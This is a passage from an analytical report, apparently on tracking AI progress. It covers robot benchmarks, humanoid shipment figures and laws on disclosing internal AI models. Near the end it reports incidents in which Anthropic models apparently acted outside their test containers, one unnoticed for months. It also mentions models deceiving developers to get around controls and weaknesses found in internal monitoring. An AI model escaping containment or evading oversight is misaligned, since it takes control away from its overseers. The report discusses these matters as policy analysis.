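METR can run a language model a thousand times with computers doing most of the work, but a robot test needs a robot, a room and someone to put the objects back after every attempt. The result also depends on object placement, camera setup and lighting, so two laboratories can get different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. Because each trial takes so much labour, real-world studies often use few of them, as Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboColosseum*. After 25 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points would take 625 trials.

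Many of the most impressive results come from companies that publish videos but no test scores. These obstacles are why robotics has no real equivalent of the ECI or METR's time horizon. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) recommends applying METR's measure of task length to robots, but finds that long real-world jobs remain largely unmeasured.

### How a robot foundation model works

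A robot foundation model turns camera images and instructions into movements. Its developers first train it on a large, varied dataset, then usually fine-tune it for particular tasks. In Epoch AI's report *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks used such a model.

A²-WLA is a recent example, which *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. In its main test, it controls a simulated robot with wheels and two arms:

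1. The model receives an instruction, the positions of the robot's joints, and recent images from cameras on its head and wrists.
2. One part of the model interprets the instruction and the images. Another predicts features of the scene a moment later.
3. A third part uses all this to produce 50 commands in a row. Each command consists of 23 numbers, enough to control the wheels, torso, arms and grippers.
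4. The robot carries out at most 32 of the commands and then takes new images. The model discards the other 18 and produces a new set.
5. If something goes wrong, a separate model pauses the robot, examines what happened and sends a correction. For example, if a coffee filter has slipped below the rim of a cup, the correction might be to lift it, line it up again and lower it.

### Comparisons on real robots

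Researchers can have each laboratory compare two models in the same room, so that the laboratories don't all have to build an identical test. Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) did this in *RoboArena* with seven academic institutions that all used the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chose a task, ran two unnamed models one after the other, and recorded which did better. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven models.

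The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that Spirit AI, a Hangzhou company, took first place in the ranking with 1,924 points, two days after an Nvidia model reached the top with 1,881. If these ratings work like chess ratings, Spirit AI's model should win about 56% of comparisons with Nvidia's. The ratings don't show how often either model finishes a task.

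RoboColosseum measures both. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, its operators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. They used four robots: a cheap small arm, a research arm, a two-armed system and Unitree's G1 humanoid. They tested five robot foundation models and three general ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7).

Without training for the specific task, no model completed more than 13% of the tasks in any of six categories, such as stacking objects or handling cloth. Success fell from 30.7% on tasks that people rated easy to 0.4% on the hardest. The general models made more progress than a robot foundation model in 394 of 901 direct comparisons and less in 265.

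The robot foundation models did far better after Nguyen and colleagues gave each of them 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site. In the 25 trials that followed, the best model averaged 82% on the small arm, 84% on the research arm and 94% on the two-armed system. On the humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks. A headline could therefore cite 0%, 13% or 94% from this one study as the state of robotics in October 2026.

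The models' ranking also changed from robot to robot. Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings at 0.24 using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. If that figure covers all four robots, the average correlation between two robots' rankings is (4 × 0.24 − 1) / 3, or about zero. The median correlation was 0.73 for the language benchmarks that Epoch used to justify the ECI. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a single score for robot ability would be much harder to defend than the ECI.

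Playground Research publishes the Robot Intelligence Index, which by 4 November combined 22 benchmarks and gave more weight to those with independent evaluators and repeatable scores. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, 23 models ranked in the top three on at least one benchmark, and 13 of those ranked in the bottom half on another. The index is the closest robotics equivalent to the ECI, but a model's rank may be a poor guide to how it would perform on a particular robot.

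### Tests in simulated homes

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge has 100 household activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and supplies 200 human-controlled demonstrations of each. The activities are simulated, so nobody has to put objects back by hand between attempts. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains that a robot that meets three of a task's four goals gets 0.75 for partial progress, but the attempt doesn't count as a full success.

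The winner of the 2025 challenge completed 12.4% of its attempts on the held-out test and 11.2% on the public one, according to BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*. A year later, the developers of A²-WLA reported 45.4% on the public tasks with their full system. The two results aren't directly comparable. Half of the 2026 activities were new, and *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-placed entry, notes that the time limit fell from 2 to 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration. Both changes probably made the test harder. But the developers reported the 45.4% themselves, and public scores can overstate performance. Nvidia's 2025 entry, for example, got 14.4% on the public tasks but 11.4% on the held-out ones.

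Test conditions can matter more than the model. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 22.48% of attempts on the simulated version of RoboDojo, another benchmark. That was ahead of all 40 public robot models, although GPT-6 Astra had received written advice on the tasks and they hadn't. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports 26.92% for the same model. Another team got 85.0% by adding software tools and about a page of guidance for each task. A tracker that listed only the model and the benchmark could show any of these scores.

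Many simulations also pause while the model computes its next action. In RT-Safe, a test of safe movement, eight models completed 19.8% of difficult routes safely when the simulation paused and 0.7% when it kept running. Using a real robot arm, AI agents spent about 30 minutes on tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds.

Trackers need regularly updated results, but *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* finds many robotics benchmarks and few live leaderboards. Researchers often test the models they have chosen, publish a paper and stop, so the results show performance at one date but not how it changes over time.

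### Counting robots instead

Shipments are easier to count than abilities are to measure, but counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. The table gives four figures for the first half of 2026, from WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

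| Who compiled the figure | Robots covered | Total | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | About 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | Over 22,000 | About 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 | – | – |
| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | Chinese makers | Over 40,000 | – | – |

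UBTech came fourth in Counterpoint's ranking, behind Galbot. According to figures from the consultancy Omdia, reported in WAM's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), UBTech shipped 1,000 robots in all of 2025, out of about 13,000 worldwide. AgiBot shipped more than 5,100 that year and Unitree 4,200, while Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics, the main American makers, shipped between 150 and 500 each.

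Zhang's total is more than twice that of Smart Analytics Global, yet both give Chinese makers about 97% of the world market. The Chinese bodies may count small manufacturers that foreign analysts miss, perhaps because the information exists only in Chinese, or they may use a looser definition of a humanoid or of a shipment. The two research firms agree more closely on growth. Smart Analytics Global puts one-year growth in shipments at a factor of 3.7, and Counterpoint puts it at nearly four. The growth rate therefore looks fairly reliable, at least if the firms' methods stayed the same, although the number of shipments is uncertain by a factor of two.

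Even a perfect count would show little about what the robots can do, because a robot that dances at trade fairs counts the same as one that works in a factory. The firms also seem to disagree about how the robots are used. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial applications at more than 70% of shipments, whereas Counterpoint expects services and industry to overtake entertainment and research only over the next five years.

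Installation figures have the same weakness. Amazon has installed more than a million robotic units in its warehouses, but Rivière and Denain note that most have limited autonomy. Investment mainly reflects expectations. Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* announces a round in which Intel Capital took part. Figure shipped at most 500 robots in 2025, by Omdia's count. Unitree began selling shares to the public in August 2026, according to Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026).

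### Figure's package-sorting livestream

In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its humanoid robots sorting packages. The robots had to find each package's barcode and place the package on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. The company had planned to run for eight hours but kept going. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that by the next morning its chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed the robots had sorted more than 30,000 packages with "zero failures". TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that the video had 10 million views. A tracker would need more information before recording the demonstration.

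| Question | What the livestream shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person control the robots remotely? | Figure denies it | An outside inspector with access to the robots' network connections |
| How many attempts were there? | One long public run, with any rehearsals unseen | A log of every run and every package |
| Was the setting new to the robots? | No, they worked at Figure's own headquarters | The same task in a warehouse they had never seen |
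| Can anyone repeat it? | Only with Figure's robots and model | Robots on loan to independent testers |

Despite the denial relayed in TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, many viewers suspected hidden operators, according to IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026). A run of more than a day makes that less likely, because the operators would have had to work in shifts and keep quiet about it, but a video can't rule it out. The suspicion has some basis, since Rivière and Denain judged that another company's household robot, 1X's Neo, was probably not acting autonomously when it watered plants on film.

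It is unclear what Adcock meant by "zero failures." He also spoke of continuous operation without failure, so he may have meant only that the robots never stopped working. In an earlier one-hour video of the same job, Figure claimed 95% accuracy. At that rate, the robots would have made errors on about 1,500 of the 30,000 packages. A careful tracker entry would give the length of the run and leave the accuracy blank.

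The livestream is still better evidence than a short edited clip, and it is good evidence of endurance. But it provides little evidence of whether the robots could adapt to other packages or another building, and Rivière and Denain consider adapting to such changes the main obstacle to wider use. When Figure introduced this generation of robot, The Decoder observed that every demonstration so far had come from the company.

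Paying customers provide a stronger check because they have a reason to complain about bad work. DYNA Robotics reported folding more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% accepted. However, towels are much more uniform than a family's laundry.

### Physical work in forecasts

Whether this gap matters to a forecaster depends on the definition of transformative AI. If it means AI that can do any job a person could do from home on a computer, the ECI and METR's chart measure roughly the right abilities, and the forecaster can ignore robots. If the definition also requires AI to cook, build houses and care for patients, the forecaster needs data on trends in physical work, which those trackers don't collect. If the definition is based on AI's effect on society, it's unclear whether the gap matters, because computer work alone might or might not change the economy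 enough to meet it.

Forecasters have only poor substitutes for the physical trend. If success rates follow the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index, the rise on BEHAVIOR's public tasks from 11.2% to 45.4% in a year would lead to 90% about 15 months later. If robots at real sites improved at the same pace from RoboColosseum's 13%, they would take about 26 months to reach 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because the two BEHAVIOR tests differ and RoboColosseum has published a single round of results. The real pace could be much slower, which would delay the date by years.

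General indices might help if better language models also made better robot controllers. On RoboDojo, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 0.88% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra, released about four months later, completed 22.48% with the same controls. But Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that the two kinds of ability have matched poorly in the past. In the 1990s, a computer beat the world chess champion but needed a person to move the pieces.

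The public record may also understate what robots can do, because RoboColosseum's eight models include none from Figure or Tesla, which develop their own. The most useful next step would be to repeat RoboColosseum's 20 practised tasks every year with the same demonstrations. The two-armed system has little room left to improve on those tasks, but the humanoid starts from zero.

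## Laws that require disclosure

To chart a model that only its developer can use, a tracker needs the date when the developer's staff started using it and a score on a scale that includes other models. Anthropic published both for Claude Mythos Preview, but no law required it to. Several governments now require AI companies to report on their most powerful models, and some of these rules cover models that the public can't use, but none of the rules would give a tracker a capability score with a date.

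| Rule | Covers unreleased models? | What the company must report | How often | To whom | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, for large developers | The same | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
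| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | The same | Every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | No |
| Illinois, SB 315, audits (from 2028) | Indirectly | An outside auditor's report on whether the company obeyed the law | Every year | The same agency | Yes, a redacted copy with a summary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if the company uses them in the EU | Mainly a general safety framework, and any serious incidents | When something changes or goes wrong | EU AI Office | Not routinely |
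| China, registration rules | No, unless the public can use the service | Details of the service, including test sets | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | Names, but no scores |
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | Yes, including planned models | Training plans, security measures and safety-test results | Continuously | Commerce Department | No |

### California, New York and Illinois

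*California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained or started training such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company must publish a report when it deploys a new model, which means making it available to a third party for use. The report must give the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, but they don't have to include benchmark scores.

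A restricted release counts as deployment unless its main purpose is to let others evaluate the model. Anthropic therefore probably had to publish some report when partners got Mythos Preview in April 2026. It voluntarily included the roughly fifteen public tests in its system card. Anthropic's early-access customers were trying the model by 26 March, 12 days before the system card came out. If those trials were mainly for evaluation, no report was due yet.

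For a model that stays inside the company, the law requires only the quarterly summary. The summary must cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The law does not require the company to name the model, say when it was first used or report test results. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff who need to know. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report that covers only safety incidents.

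California nearly required more. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it became law, lists the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure rules, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold.

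New York copied much of this. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also register every two years, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts as required details. The same provision lets the responsible office ask for more information, so it might be able to request a list of internal models.

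The New York act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use assessments filed under section 1421 from the state's freedom of information law, but the quarterly summaries fall under section 1422. A journalist might try to use this gap to obtain a summary, but the attempt would probably fail because the act also requires a confidential channel for the summaries.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the other two, companies must describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment". The Illinois auditor must describe every departure from the law, and the company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report, according to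 Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit might therefore reveal the existence of an internal model for which the company had failed to file a summary, but it wouldn't show how good the model was, because the auditor checks compliance.

Illinois also requires the confidential quarterly summaries. Its own annual public report starts in 2029. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the report will contain anonymised information about incidents, recommended changes to the law and other relevant developments.

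Employees could fill some of the gaps, but their legal protection is narrow. California protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only if they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. That doesn't cover talking to a journalist, as some employees did when they described their companies' unreleased models to Axios. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

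### The EU, China and the revoked federal order

Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models depends on how courts read several provisions together. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think it usually does. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law) treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Staff rarely use a model without tools or software around it, so most internal models in use would qualify. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but that exemption shouldn't cover systems used to speed up the development of a commercial model.

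The details are in the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. It requires a Model Report with test results and a description of how the company has used the model, including whether it helped develop other models. This would be the most useful document for a tracker in any of these regimes. But Kwon and Casper note that the report is due when a company places a model on the market, so for internal models regulators mainly see a "high-level description" of the company's safety procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, a Model Report should be due for internal models too. Even then, the report would go to the regulator and not to the public.

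China publishes the names of the AI services it registers, while none of the American states publishes the names of models. But China's registry covers only services offered to the public, so it would miss internal and unreleased models.

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement with a wider reach. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones, and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Evo 2, a DNA model trained with well over 10^23 FLOP, came out a month later. Revoking the order did not directly affect trackers, because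 the reports were never meant for publication, but it did end the government's best source of information about models still in training.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a replacement, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and even model weights. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model whose developer hasn't complied, and it defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the company. The ban would have little effect on a developer that never released its model.

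### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper describe three kinds of weakness in these rules, each of which would also create problems for a tracker that relied on the resulting data.

*Unclear scope.* California and New York require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Fifty engineers using a model for two weeks might or might not count. Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duty on what a model does, for instance whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. The alternative is a mechanical rule, such as a threshold for the total computing power spent running the model, which they say is easier to verify but may not reflect risk well. A mechanical rule would still be better for a tracker, because every company would use the same starting event and the dates would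 be comparable.

An assessment of an internal model can quickly go out of date. No outside customers depend on the model staying the same, so its developer can retrain it daily, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January and changes it every day in February. Each change is too small to trigger a new disclosure under the company's own criteria, yet by March the model may be substantially more capable. A tracker would have to tie any score to a dated snapshot of the model, as it already must for the two versions of Mythos Preview.

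A regulator can demand documents only if it knows which company to ask and what to ask for. Customers, researchers and competitors soon notice problems with a released model, but not with an internal one. New York's register will identify the developers, but the quarterly summaries don't show regulators what to ask for, because they contain no underlying test data and neither state has a way to check them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit their protocols in advance.

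### What developers could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific list of information to disclose, in four categories. It defines an internally deployed model by its tasks, such as AI research or generating training data, so a model can qualify even if customers also use it.

| Category | Examples | Use to a tracker |
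|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, relation to public models, share of internal computing spent on running internal models | Direct |
| Usage | Types of task, how long the model works without supervision, share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Indirect, as a sign of how far staff trust the model |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat the safeguards, scores on tests of misaligned behaviour | Little |
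| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, how the company handles incidents | Little, though a change in access could help to date a model |

If companies publicly reported everything on the list, trackers would have most of what they need. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report scores on a few public tests relevant to AI research, such as RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) and SWE-Bench Pro (programming), after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They acknowledge that the best models may soon score too high on both tests for the results to be informative.

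Charnock and colleagues' shorter list of four priority items is less useful for measuring progress. It covers the behaviour a company monitors, the safeguards it uses, the share of training changes that an expert reviews, and broadly how internal models differ from public ones in relevant fields. Only the last concerns capability, and a company could answer it in one sentence without giving a number. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use and how long its tasks were, but gave both a lower priority. That is reasonable for judging safety, but the length of use may be the most valuable item for measuring progress because it gives the date of first internal use.

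A fixed reporting schedule would have helped only slightly with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, so a report at the end of March would have come 35 days later, only a week before the company announced the model. With reports every 90 days, the average wait would be 45 days. The benefit is much greater for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which has no planned release and therefore no system card.

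### Voluntary disclosure

The existing capability figures for Model 2 come from Anthropic's voluntary August Risk Report. These reports cover all the company's models, including those it runs only internally. According to Anthropic, they may satisfy some legal requirements but aren't designed to satisfy them all, and the company addresses the rest in separate documents. Outsiders can't compare the public version with the confidential filings, so they can't tell whether California's officials know more about Model 2 than the public does.

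The reports also go out of date quickly. In its February report, Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.6 its most capable model and the one its staff used most, but staff received Mythos Preview on the 24th of that month. The company can redact what it likes, and one appendix of the February report contains only a heading and the word "redacted".

Outside evaluators can reduce the need to trust a company's own account. Charnock and colleagues report that METR assessed the risks from the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which let it use the models. They also report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that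 OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator with access to several companies could run the same tests on all their internal models. This would settle disputes that no single company's report can, such as whether Model 2 was the world's best model in July. Trackers would benefit only if the evaluator could publish the results, and the companies would presumably want a say in that. The companies' cooperation would also be voluntary, unlike compliance with a law, so they could withdraw it.

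The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a weaker source of data. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which would by itself produce a public capability figure.

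| Route | Who checks the information? | Who decides what the public sees? | Capability figure for an internal model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, for Model 2 |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluator | The company and the evaluator, by agreement | Possible |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Mainly the company | Not required |

### What Anthropic did not tell a member of Congress

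In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents that occurred during cybersecurity evaluations of its models. Representative Greg Casar of Texas sent the company questions on 10 August, and it replied two weeks later. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions.

The gaps Casar lists are mostly about internal models. He had asked how often in the past year a model deployed inside Anthropic had acted outside the container meant to confine it, whether the company had told any government body, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. According to Casar, the reply didn't address these points. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but it didn't fully specify which models, dates and kinds of test they covered, and it didn't release the logs. Casar gives only his side of the exchange, and he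 acknowledges that Anthropic had promised further investigation and an independent review by METR.

A letter from one member of Congress has no legal force, so Anthropic was free to leave questions unanswered. A committee could have issued a subpoena. The state laws might not have produced the answers either. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An escape from a test environment that hurt nobody could easily fall outside both definitions.

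Another weakness is that California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident. According to Anthropic's account, as relayed by Casar, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, so the deadline would not have started during that time.

### Objections and replies

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Disclosing that a large model is finished could reveal a company's plans to competitors months before release, and how it divides computing power between research and customers is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies could give such details to regulators first and publish them later, or publish relative figures instead of raw ones. A tracker needs only a date and one general score, much less than they propose. Anthropic has published figures of this kind for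 two unreleased models, so it must have thought the risk acceptable. However, it could choose when to publish them, unlike a company under a legal duty to disclose.

The security risk of disclosure depends on the kind of information disclosed. A description of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues would therefore send such details through secure channels and publish only general accounts. A capability score does not describe safeguards, but it can show thieves which model is most worth stealing. Kwon and Casper warn that governments may treat internal models as intelligence targets, and that competition discourages companies from spending enough to protect them. Foreign intelligence services presumably watch the leading companies anyway, so a general score would add little to what they know. A very high score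 for hacking could add more, so it would be sensible to give it only to regulators until defenders have had time to prepare.

Disclosure might also encourage rivals to race. If OpenAI learned that Anthropic had moved much of its computing power to internal research, it might do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose confidential reports for the most sensitive figures, which would protect against racing but keep those figures from trackers. Publication could also reduce racing, because a rival that hears only rumours about an unreleased model may greatly overestimate the developer's lead. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The risk of racing seems a better argument for delaying publication than for permanent secrecy.

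The cost of reporting is the easiest objection to answer. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate it, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. After that, the company can reuse material from system cards and confidential filings. Difficult tests take effort, and METR needs one to two weeks per model to run its own, but this is a small expense for a company with revenue above $500 million. Having to wait for the results before staff could use the model would be a bigger problem, so a law should let the company report after they start using it.

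Companies may look less closely at their own models if they have to publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about reviews of internal governance, but it also applies to capability tests. A rule that covers "any assessment", like California's, makes the problem worse because a company that runs fewer assessments has less to summarise. Naming the required tests in advance would remove most of the incentive to test less.

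### Delayed, banded and combined figures

Trackers would lose little from a delay in disclosure. If companies had to publish each internal model's date of first use and general score six months after first use, the chart of the internal frontier would be complete except for the last six months. Analysts could measure the release lag by comparing the dates when internal and public models reached the same score, and could then tell real acceleration from a change in the lag. Six months should also be long enough to protect most commercial advantages, since another company has typically matched a record on Epoch's index after about 15 weeks.

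Figures published after a delay don't show the current level. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises 7 points during a six-month delay, and a sudden jump inside a company would stay hidden for the whole period. This matters most to governments, which could receive the same figures immediately and in confidence.

Companies could instead publish a range. With bands 5 points wide, the middle of the band would be at most 2.5 points from the true score, or about two months of progress. That is no worse than the uncertainty in many of Epoch's own scores. But the edges of the bands can mislead. Mythos 5 scored 159.5 on Anthropic's internal index, so Model 2, which was 1.5 points better, would be at about 161. A boundary at 160 would put the two models in different bands and make the 1.5-point difference look like 5 points. Companies would do better to use bands for the model's lead over their best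 public model, such as "less than 2 points", "2 to 5 points" and "more than 5 points".

Third, a regulator could combine the figures. It could publish the highest score of any internal model without naming the company, which would show the internal frontier among the companies that report. With so few leading developers, this would provide little anonymity. A company whose best model scored 165 would know from a published figure of 170 that a rival was ahead, and could probably guess which one. An average would protect the leader better but wouldn't show where the frontier was.

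New York might be able to try this without a new law. From January 2028, the responsible office must publish an annual report, which can include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report must not disclose trade secrets, but a single combined figure might not disclose any. The office has no clear right to the scores, so it would have to require them through the registration form or persuade companies to add them to their quarterly summaries.

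### What disclosure laws can't reach

These laws bind foreign developers only if they have some connection to the jurisdiction. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It could cover a Chinese company that sells a model to New Yorkers, but would not cover one that uses a stronger model only in Hangzhou. American companies may also be able to avoid some duties by choosing where they use a model. Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as covering systems used internally within the EU, so a company could try to avoid the act by keeping a model away from its European offices.

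Better disclosure in one country could distort international comparisons. If American companies published their internal models' scores and Chinese companies didn't, China would appear further behind than it is on any chart that combined internal and public models. To avoid this, a tracker would have to plot public models separately and compare countries using only those.

The California and New York laws also don't cover classified work. Both states exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a company need not assess what an intelligence agency lawfully does with the company's model. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and Empire AI, a public computing consortium.

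The compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP excludes most of the smaller and more specialised systems that trackers miss. Evo 2 used about a forty-fifth of that amount, and the UAE's Falcon 180B about a twenty-sixth. Even GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall well below it. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

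The revenue threshold leaves the most awkward gap. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model above 10^26 FLOP and use it only for its own research. It might then have no revenue, and unless a larger company controlled it, it would not have to send California a quarterly summary.
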